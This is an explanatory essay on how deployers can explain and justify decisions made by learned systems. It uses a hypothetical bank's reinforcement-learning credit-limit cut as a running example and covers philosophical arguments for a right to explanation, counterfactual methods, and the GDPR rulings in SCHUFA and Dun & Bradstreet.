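# Justifying the decisions of learned systems: legal and ethical standards, and how inspection of modular reinforcement-learning systems can meet them

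## What is being justified, and to whom?

A learned decision system is a computer system whose rule for choosing is learned from data or experience rather than written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to set credit limits, employers to sort applications, hospitals to rank patients and carmakers to steer vehicles. The output is often formally a recommendation that staff can follow or ignore, but Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that the resulting decision is no less consequential.

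People affected by a system's decision, and the institutions that act for them, can ask for an explanation, a justification or both. An explanation is an account of how or why the system produced its output. A justification is an account of why the decision was acceptable under a norm such as a law, a company policy or a safety target. Computer scientists have worked mainly on explanation, under the name "explainable AI", which the US military research agency DARPA introduced in a 2016 call for proposals. Courts, regulators and the people affected usually need a justification as well.

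### One decision, four questions

Suppose a bank's system reviews credit-card accounts every month, and in March it cuts one customer's limit from €4,000 to €1,500, although she has never missed a payment. The bank's letter mentions only "a review of your account". In the field's terms, she is the affected person, the cut is an adverse decision, the bank is the deployer, and the software firm that built the system is the developer.

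The customer wants to know why the bank cut her limit, whether it holds false information about her, and what would restore the old limit. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made much the same point in a 2022 advisory opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit, saying that a person who knows the specific reasons can try to improve her credit standing, or correct the record where the lender relied on wrong or inadequate information. A description of the software will not help her much if she wants to contest the cut. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires access to its rationale.

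Her complaint goes to a reviewer at the bank, who has to confirm the cut or reverse it. He needs to know what information the system had and what it lacked, for example that she changed jobs in February and her salary arrived late. Human committees have historically set card limits at Venezuelan banks, according to *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (Pestana and Areyan, 2025), which proposes a learned model for limit increases because the expected growth in cardholders is making committee decisions unworkable.

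A regulator looks at the account as one of many thousands, and asks whether the cuts fall more heavily on one group of customers, whether the bank tested the system before using it, and who can switch it off. A court has to decide a single dispute, using the evidence the parties bring to determine whether this cut breached a particular duty.

No single document would satisfy all four. A breakdown of the factors in her case does not show how the system treats groups. Her file could also contain somebody else's unpaid loan even if an audit of every cut that year found no problems.

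### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability, in a narrow sense, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the same structure applies to a bank.

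Scholars disagree on whether the definition should include consequences, and some would stop at judgement. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from giving out information at will. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still effective in getting redress. Transparency alone does not meet his definition. A bank that publishes a description of its model gives possible forums information they could use, but no specific forum need ever examine it.

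Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, so in the credit case the bank, not the model, has to answer for the decision. The customer is a weak forum because she can ask questions and close her account, but must go to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court for a judgement with consequences. The reviewer is both forum and actor, since he questions the team that runs the system and then answers to his own superiors.

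Bovens describes two difficulties that are acute for learned systems. The first is the problem of "many eyes", in which different forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. The second is the problem of "many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A data supplier, the developer, the managers who chose the system's objective and the reviewer all had a part in the €1,500 limit. Courts and regulators often deal with this by holding the organisation liable as a whole, so they need not find the responsible individual. Bovens thinks it morally more adequate to judge each person by their actual contribution, but that requires knowing who did what.

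### A true explanation of an unjustified decision

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple and fully readable rule for allocating donated organs. It relies on legitimate factors and weighs them properly, except that it reduces a patient's chance by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. The explanation for that patient's lower chance is complete and true, and anyone who reads it can see that the decision was arbitrary.

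The three authors draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is whatever moved an agent to act, good or bad, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. Explanations need motivating reasons and justifications need normative ones, and a reason can be of one kind without being the other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences can offer AI, likewise describes a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. Babic and his co-authors draw a comparison with an American appeal judge, who checks whether the trial judge made errors and gave sound reasons but does not look for the trial judge's true motives.

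They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can be trusted even when nobody can explain it. That claim depends on when a good track record is enough, and their example gives some reason for caution. People can object to the sports-car clause because they can read it. If the same clause were in an unreadable model, and few patients owned such a car, a reduction of a tenth might never show up in outcome statistics.

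In the credit case, a decision can also be wrong because the system applied a sound rule to incorrect facts. Suppose it cut a customer's limit because of a recent default, but the default belonged to someone else with the same name. "Recent default" is then a true explanation of the output, and it also gives the customer their best argument for reversing the decision.

Some writers use "justification" more narrowly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition of justification as an answer to why we should believe a prediction is correct. That definition is too narrow here, because the bank may be right that this customer has become more likely to default and still have broken its contractual promise to give her notice.

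### How a system learned by reinforcement chooses

Most credit models are trained by supervised learning on past cases with known outcomes. Training produces a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from a borrower's record to a probability of default. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023) explain that card limits suit this approach because the decisions form a sequence. Each change of limit alters the money that the lender must set aside against losses, which affects the next round of changes.

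Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), in *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, built such a system at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg and trained it on simulated German card accounts. Their design supplies an example for each of the basic terms:

- The situation, or state, is what the system has to go on. Here it consists of five numbers per customer, among them the current probability of default, the share of the limit in use and the three-month trend in that share.
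- The action is what the system can do. It can leave the limit alone or raise it, in steps, by up to 40 per cent.
- The reward is expected revenue minus expected losses.
- The policy is the learned rule that maps each situation to an action.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the immediate reward matters.

Neither this system nor that of Alfonso-Sánchez and her colleagues can lower a limit; the invented bank has added that action to the list.

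Training in this style estimates an action value, Q(s,a), for each action a in each situation s:

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward in the month of the action, r₁ is the reward a month later, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes, assuming the system takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Once trained, the system selects the action with the highest Q.

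Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving the customer's limit alone would bring expected profits of €20, €20 and then a loss of €60 over three months, while cutting it would bring €8 each month. With γ at 0.9, leaving it alone is worth 20 + 18 − 48.6 = −€10.60 and cutting it is worth 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 = €21.68, so the system cuts the limit. With γ at 0, the comparison is €20 against €8, so the system leaves the limit alone. Nothing about the customer differs between the two calculations. A list of the facts in her file would therefore omit part of the reason for the cut, which is the value of γ that an engineer chose for the whole portfolio.

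"Cutting had the higher Q" is a true explanation, and it means that the bank expected to earn more by cutting. Whether profit is enough to justify the decision depends on which norm applies. Bousoulas and Grassitelli's reward includes revenue and losses but no term for fairness, though they list fairness constraints among possible improvements.

### Systems in parts

A module is a part of a system with its own function, which people can examine or change with limited effect on the rest. Engineers design some modules deliberately. Bousoulas and Grassitelli keep the model that predicts default outside the component that sets limits, so that the bank's risk team can validate the predictions independently. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) describes another such design, hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper controller picks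 a subgoal and a lower one picks the actions to pursue it.

Other modules are parts that researchers find after training, in a network that was not designed with separate modules. They look for groups of units or patterns of activity that do a recognisable job, then have to test whether the boundary they have drawn reflects a real division in how the network works.

Designed boundaries also need testing. Bousoulas and Grassitelli write that the bank could update its default model without retraining the limit-setting part, but their proposed further work includes testing whether the system needs retraining in economic downturns. A change in one module can put the next in situations that were absent from its training, even when the design clearly separates the two.

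### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as the March cut, while a global explanation concerns the system's behaviour in general. The customer and the reviewer need a local explanation, the regulator mostly needs a global one, and a court may require both.

If designers keep a model simple enough to read, such as a short sum of weighted factors, an explanation is available before the first decision. For a large neural network, analysts usually have to construct one afterwards ("post hoc"), which they can do only if the deployer kept the right data. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* treats this record-keeping as a precondition for any later explanation or audit.

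Three families of post hoc method are common. Attribution methods divide one output among the inputs. Tajouri and colleagues give a loan example using a method called SHAP, in which the average score is 0.4. Recent defaults add 0.3, low income adds 0.2 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, so the applicant scores 0.8 and is refused. Stand-in models are simpler models that imitate the original. A method called LIME, for example, varies the applicant's data slightly, records the original model's outputs and fits a short weighted sum to them. Counterfactual explanations state a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result, such as an income higher by a given amount.

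For a similar applicant, the same authors give a LIME formula with weights of 0.7 on recent defaults, −0.3 on income and 0.2 on age. They conclude that defaults were the main cause of the refusal, and the applicant would probably agree. A regulator would look first at the weight on age, and would want to know whether the lender's model uses age or only LIME's stand-in for it does.

That is a question about faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of LIME and SHAP because they see the resulting explanations as rationalisations. A linear approximation to a nonlinear model is accurate only near one point, so the weights that fit one applicant will not fit the next. For some forums, a plausible rationalisation is not enough. In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), a circular it has since archived, the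 CFPB held that a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered.

### What changes the standard

What counts as an answer depends on who is asking. An engineer hunting for a fault can work with Q-values and network weights, which would be useless to the customer. Glanois and colleagues note that a good explanation may be completely different for an end-user, a system designer and a legislator.

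The need for justification also depends on the stakes. Mittelstadt observes that how a model reached its output may be irrelevant where errors have little or no impact. Few people need reasons for a film recommendation, but someone who loses more than half of their available credit has a greater need for them, particularly when rent is due.

When a justification is needed also depends on whether the harm can be undone. The bank can later restore the limit and refund a late fee, but nobody can take back a transplanted organ or reverse a fatal collision. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, although he adds that actors often anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust beforehand. If the harm would be permanent, an account after the event comes too late for the person harmed, so the deployer needs to have its justification ready before putting the system into use.

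Finally, public and private deciders have different duties to justify their decisions. A public body exercises powers the law gives it, and may have to answer to elected representatives, courts, auditors, professional bodies and citizens' groups, each with its own criteria. A private bank has more freedom to choose its customers and terms, and must explain its decisions where a statute, a contract or its own undertaking requires it to. A welfare agency that used the same technique to reduce a monthly benefit would have to show that it had the legal power to do so before anyone asked how the model works.

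## Why are people owed reasons, and when is a good track record enough?

Statutes require some banks and agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone who uses a learned system to make decisions about people is morally obliged to give them. Some argue that people need reasons to respond to decisions that change their lives. Others note that doctors prescribe drugs that work without always knowing how, and see no need to ask more of a well-tested system.

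### The ability to plead one's own case

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that scored schoolteachers so that the city could identify the weak ones and consider firing them. Teachers who lost their jobs found nobody who could tell them why. Sarah Bax, a colleague who taught maths, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, builds a general argument on complaints like hers:

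1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests to those who decide, to plan around the rules and to get mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque rules threaten that interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide them at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
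5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Under the second premise, the right covers private institutions only where they hold unavoidable power over people or distribute goods that matter to justice, so that staying out is not a real option. A bank plausibly qualifies in a society where people need credit to study or rent a home, but a film service does not. The argument does not depend on computers, so a human bureaucracy with secret rules would violate the same right.

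A sceptic might object to the third premise that evidence of wrongdoing would do just as well as reasons. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. Most applicants do not have that expertise to draw on. When they learn that they were rejected because of a credit score, most do not know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one, so they cannot see what to object to.

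The fourth premise is the most open to objection. A simple account of a complex model may be false, an accurate one may be unreadable, and one tailored to each person would be expensive. In response, Vredenburgh limits what deployers owe people to a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, information about what generally causes good outcomes such as repayment, and free access to experts, who would help them much as caseworkers used to help welfare claimants. Deployers do not usually owe an account of what produced a particular decision.

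Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which treated yearly income as if people earned it evenly through the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in six months, then nothing in the other six, when she claimed benefits. The system would assign her A$1,000 of income for every fortnight of the year and demand money back for fortnights when she earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could spot this mistake without seeing their own calculations.

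That rule was one line of arithmetic, though. If a bank disclosed only that its model "weighs repayment history and use of credit", the customer whose limit fell to €1,500 would not discover that the bank had recorded a stranger's default against her. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate descriptions, and she argues that whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. If the stakes are low, the right does not apply. If they are high and the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, the right rules out systems whose rules people have no chance to understand. Rougher descriptions are acceptable for decisions that distribute benefits.

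In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. According to a 2025 notice by MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the motives for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and that society should judge those systems by their outcomes. These objections are strongest when someone demands an explanation for a single output of a complex model. They apply less to Bax's question, because a city can explain why it chose a particular measure of good teaching however complicated the model is.

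### Reasons that other people could accept

The philosopher Reuben Binns starts from the problem that a deployer can give reasons that satisfy only itself. His first premise is that every model contains debatable assumptions about knowledge, such as whether a correlation is good enough grounds for a decision, and about values, such as whether it is fair to judge someone by how similar people behaved. His second is that neither the deployer's standards nor those of the person affected can settle the matter alone. Accountability would be a formality if a lender had to meet only its own standards, but a customer could veto even an accurate and fair system if hers were decisive. Binns concludes that deployers must justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept, an idea political philosophers call public reason.

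The principle applies to people who complain about a decision as well as to those who make it. A letting agency could not defend a scoring system that had learned from past landlords to give tenants of one religion lower scores. If the agency removed this bias, a tenant of another religion could not object that he had lost the advantage it gave him.

Public reason has mostly served as a test for laws, which the state backs with force, and philosophers dispute how far it applies to private companies. Binns allows that governments may face stricter demands. Public reason also doesn't settle how detailed a justification must be. Almost anyone can accept the reason "We lend to people who are likely to repay", and a bank could give it for a model that nobody understands. Binns thinks that a system's goal may sometimes matter more than how it reaches an output, but he adds that a deployer who can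 say only that a neural network produced the result may fail by default. His argument gives the regulator good grounds to ask what the bank's system is for and what it relies on, but gives the customer weaker grounds to ask about her own account in March. Karlan and Kugelberg reject the public-reason version of the right as well.

### What a challenge needs

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer conclude in *Beyond explainability* (2021) that explanations alone cannot make an algorithmic decision legitimate. Contesting a decision means claiming that it breaches some standard, but an explanation does not depend on any standard outside the system. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) illustrates the problem with a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. She understands the refusal but may still have no way to show that it was wrong.

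*Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts their distinction between explanation and justification and relates it to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument. Applied to the card limit, the layout looks like this:

| Part of the argument | In the credit case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank may cut the limit to €1,500 |
| Data | Her salary arrived late in February |
| Warrant, the rule linking data to claim | Late income is a sign of higher risk |
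| Backing, the authority for the rule | The card contract and the bank's lending policy |
| Qualifier | The rule applies only to recent months |
| Rebuttal, a condition that defeats the claim | The customer has just changed employer |

A causal account of the decision would fill in the second row and perhaps the third. The customer's best argument might be in the last row.

A customer blamed for a stranger's default still needs an accurate account of what caused the bank's decision, as well as the norm that applies to it. She wins her challenge by showing what the bank relied on, and the bank could cite a sound policy that its model had not followed.

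Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that justification serves fairness, trustworthiness, contestability and planning better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings does. They define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Such an account helps someone who suspects a mistake only if she or somebody acting for her can check it.

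### Rules that people can read but cannot make sense of

Suppose the bank publishes its rule in full. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two reasons readers might still be dissatisfied. The model may be inscrutable, meaning open to inspection but too complex to follow. Or it may be nonintuitive, meaning that people can follow it but it rests on statistical relationships that defy intuition. Binns mentions online lenders that looked at whether applicants used capital letters correctly on forms. A rule that deducts ten points for missing capitals is easy to understand, but hardly anyone could say why capitalization should bear on repaying a loan.

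A system is inscrutable when people cannot tell what rules it follows. A simpler model or a list of the main factors may solve this problem by describing the rules, but that does not show whether the rules are good. When a rule is nonintuitive, people already have a complete description of it but still want to know why the rule is as it is, which requires a justification.

People easily overlook the step from describing a rule to evaluating it when the rule is familiar. Most people told that missed payments lower a score would approve at once, because they assume that someone who has missed payments is likely to miss more. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the unacknowledged bridge between description and evaluation. Intuition is enough when a rule is obviously good or obviously bad. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined, and those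 just look strange. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision is justified. If so, techniques that only simplify a model leave much of that assessment to intuition.

Selbst and Barocas would look outside the model, at how its developers built it. Documents can show which alternatives the developers tried and dropped, what constraints they worked under and how much care they took. Such documents would give limited help to a regulator faced with the capital-letters rule. The rule might work because it picks out people with little schooling, and a developer could carefully record that finding, but the record could not settle whether a lender may hold poor schooling against an applicant.

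The two problems also occur together in practice. An inscrutable model can contain a nonintuitive rule, and someone has to find that rule before anyone can ask for its rationale.

### What would have changed the outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which do not require describing the model. These explanations are meant to help a refused applicant understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to succeed next time.

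To find a small change that would have been enough, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that stays close to the real record x but gives the desired output y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term grows as the output misses its target, and λ sets how much that counts. The second term, d, is the distance between the two records. One measure the three authors favour divides the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies in the data, which allows the computer to add up changes in euros, months and percentages.

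Suppose the card customer would have kept her limit if she had been using 60 per cent of it instead of 85, or if she had been in her job for 13 months instead of one. The software divides each change by the amount that factor typically varies. If the share in use typically varies by 20 percentage points and time in a job by 24 months, the distances are 25/20 = 1.25 and 12/24 = 0.5. The software reports the job because its distance is smaller. But she might be able to pay down her balance within a week, whereas she would have to wait a year to reach 13 months in the job.

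Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan replied in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). One assumption they criticise is the one that fails here, that the spread of the data shows how changes in different features compare for a real person. They identify others:

- A change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do.
- Following the advice may have costs elsewhere in her life, for example if she pays down the card with the rent money.
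- The model may change. By the time she reaches 60 per cent, a retrained version may require 50.
- More of a good thing may not always help. A model trained for profit might favour a fall from 85 to 60 per cent but penalise a fall to 5, since a customer who barely uses her card earns the bank little.

To fix these faults and recommend something feasible, the bank would have to learn much more about the customer's life, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would intrude on it. The bank also chooses which of several true counterfactuals to report, and the three critics warn that this choice gives deployers a great deal of unchecked power.

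Helping people contest decisions is the hardest aim to meet. Advice on what to change assumes the decision was correct, while someone contesting it claims it was wrong. "Without the default in January, you would have kept your limit" is useful to a customer who never defaulted, and if changing only her ethnicity would have changed the decision, that would be strong evidence of discrimination. But knowing that she would have kept her limit with a lower balance does not tell her whether the bank should have used her balance in this way. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far these explanations help people contest decisions, and also cites the concern that most laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret them correctly.

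To help people succeed next time, Vredenburgh would tell them what generally enables borrowers to repay rather than which inputs affect one lender's model, partly because people can improve those inputs without becoming better able to repay.

### When results are enough

Alex John London challenged the demand for explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

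1. Doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism they do not understand, provided that good tests have shown the effects. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Plausible theories about mechanisms have sometimes led doctors to harmful or useless treatments.
3. Researchers can test the accuracy of an opaque learned system without understanding its mechanism.
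4. Medicine should therefore not prefer a less accurate system merely because people can explain it.

London adds that hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have validated it. This is a strong argument within medicine, although it is difficult to decide what counts as adequate evidence for a learned treatment policy.

The case for relying on a track record does not carry over easily from medicine to credit. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients, withhold it from comparable ones, and see how both groups fare. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. It could fill part of the gap by lending to a random sample of the people its model would refuse. Suppose 30% of them default, compared with 5% of the people the model accepts. The lender then knows that its model picks out a much riskier group,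 but also that the model would have refused the 70% who repaid.

A larger trial would make these figures more precise, but it would not show that any refusal was deserved. A drug trial measures recovery, which doctor and patient both want, while the lender's trial measures the lender's losses. The card-limit system, to which Vredenburgh's argument would apply, could build an excellent track record just by making money if its designers rewarded it for revenue minus losses. Whether the customer deserved the cut to her limit depends on a norm, such as a promise in her contract or a rule against discrimination, and the trial's designers would have to choose that norm before they could count breaches of it. A patient can also normally decline the pill, but nobody asked the customer to consent to the cut.

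Welfare differs even more from medicine, because a claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money. If an agency's system decides 10,000 claims and gets 98 per cent of them right, it gets 200 wrong. The 9,800 correct decisions do not weaken the entitlement of anyone it wrongly refused.

Even in medicine, the argument fits treatment better than allocation. Results can show which drug works, but deciding who should receive the next kidney also involves fairness. The penalty for driving a red sports car in Babic and colleagues' example would therefore be objectionable however well the rest of the rule performed.

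A track record is most persuasive when people agree on what counts as success and can observe it, and when the people harmed by errors also share the benefits and can opt out. A spam filter meets these conditions if users can look in the spam folder. A decision to cut someone's credit meets few of them. Reliability is still necessary, because a lender whose model is no better than chance could not justify its refusals, however good its reasons.

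Philosophers disagree about how much weight accuracy should carry. Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* discusses four papers which argue that opaque algorithms do not need to be explained. A later article, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), argues for requiring explanations.

### One standard for people and machines?

A bank manager who cut the limit by hand might give a reason that had little to do with why he did it. In 2019, John Zerilli and three co-authors reviewed evidence that people have limited insight into their own decisions, and argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People justify their actions to one another in terms of beliefs and aims, and others accept this without asking about neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that people should ask for the same type of explanation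 from algorithms. On this view, the bank could say that its system expected losses on the account and was built to avoid them, without describing the network's inner workings.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They discuss automated transport as one area where this double standard matters.

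Two differences between managers and models give their position some support. If a manager says he was worried about the customer's new job, a colleague can question him, and he will look inconsistent if he ignores the same fact in the next case. An analyst's description of what a model "expects" does not bind the model, and may be wrong about the next customer. A fault in the model can also affect every account in the portfolio, whereas one manager's prejudice affects only the accounts he handles.

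Models are also easier to test than people. An auditor can run a model on 10,000 customer files, change only the age in each and compare the results, which nobody can do with a manager. Zerilli et al. have a good point that a full description of a network would often help no one. But if a better check takes little effort, the fact that no human decision-maker could undergo it is a weak objection to using it.

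Vredenburgh would hold algorithms to a standard at least as strict as the one for people, partly because software makes some explanations easy to produce. That reason depends on the explanations being accurate. If post hoc tools yield only rationalisations, as Babic and colleagues believe, the bank would be giving its customer an account much like that of the manager who misreports his own motives.

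## What must be explained under European and British law?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the main source of duties to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the credit case, the controller is the bank. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers and deployers, and a directive on platform work covers people such as drivers and couriers. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions.

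### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
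- The person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked.

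In the credit case, suppose no employee looked at the customer's account until she complained about the cut. The reviewer who then reads her file provides the human intervention she is entitled to, but software alone still made the cut. Losing more than half of her available credit is probably a significant effect, so the bank would need one of the three exceptions. It could argue that monthly reviews are necessary to perform the card contract. She could reply that staff could have done the reviews instead.

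### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71 lists, among the safeguards people should have, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties of their own, and neither Article 15 nor Article 22 contains the word "explanation".

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a controller can give in advance, from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. They argued that Article 15 requires only the general account, because it refers to "envisaged" consequences, which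 are still in the future, and because lawmakers had considered putting an explicit right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. On the narrow reading, by contrast, the bank could send the same leaflet about its scoring methods to every customer who asked.

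### When a score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from other companies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the score to its clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its clients made the decisions.

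If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, it would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, by reading "decision" broadly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

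The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A scoring company therefore needs one of the three exceptions to apply. If it relies on a national law, that law must provide safeguards, including suitable statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and a way for people to challenge the result.

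A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the score. This limits the ruling's reach. If a lender refused 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score would be the decision. If it refused 55 and lent to the other 45 after considering their income and savings, the scoring company would have a much better argument that the lender made the decision.

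The same reasoning could apply inside a modular system. Suppose one company supplies the model that predicts default and another supplies the component that sets card limits. If the limit almost always followed the default prediction, the first company might have made the decision without seeing the limit. If the second component also relied substantially on how the customer used her card, the bank would be the more obvious candidate for decision-maker.

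### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU set out what people can ask for under Article 15(1)(h) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed trade secrecy and challenged the order in court, but in 2019 the court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h).

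Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, thought this was enough. CK then asked the Vienna Administrative Court to enforce it, and that court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert wanted the agency to provide:

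- the personal data it had processed to produce each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value; and
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account she received.

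There was good reason to want a check, because the information CK received showed her credit as very good, even though the operator had refused her a €10 contract for insufficient credit.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people cannot usefully express their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information they receive must let them understand those reasons. A generic leaflet would therefore not be enough.

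A controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she should understand how the controller used those data. The controller must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

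The Court held that a controller cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. So the central item on the expert's list is not a sufficient explanation, and a bank cannot satisfy its customer's request by sending her network weights or a table of action values, however accurate.

For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The Court said only that this could be sufficient, so controllers may choose other methods. The Court did not say which counterfactual a controller should report when several are true.

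The words "actually applied" make accuracy part of the legal duty, so a simple, plausible account of some other calculation would not satisfy it. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's equal weighting gave CK a good score but the profile it sent to the operator gave her a bad one, the agency must explain how it produced the profile the operator used.

The bank might write to the card customer: "We looked at your repayments, the date your salary arrived and how much of your limit you use. The late salary in February counted most. If it had arrived on time, we would have kept your limit at €4,000." A court would probably accept the form of this answer, but the bank would still be in breach if the system had actually relied on a stranger's default recorded in her file.

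She should also request the data themselves to discover that mistake. The Court pointed out that the right to check whether personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the right to information about the logic. A customer who asks only for an explanation could receive a clear description of a calculation based on false data.

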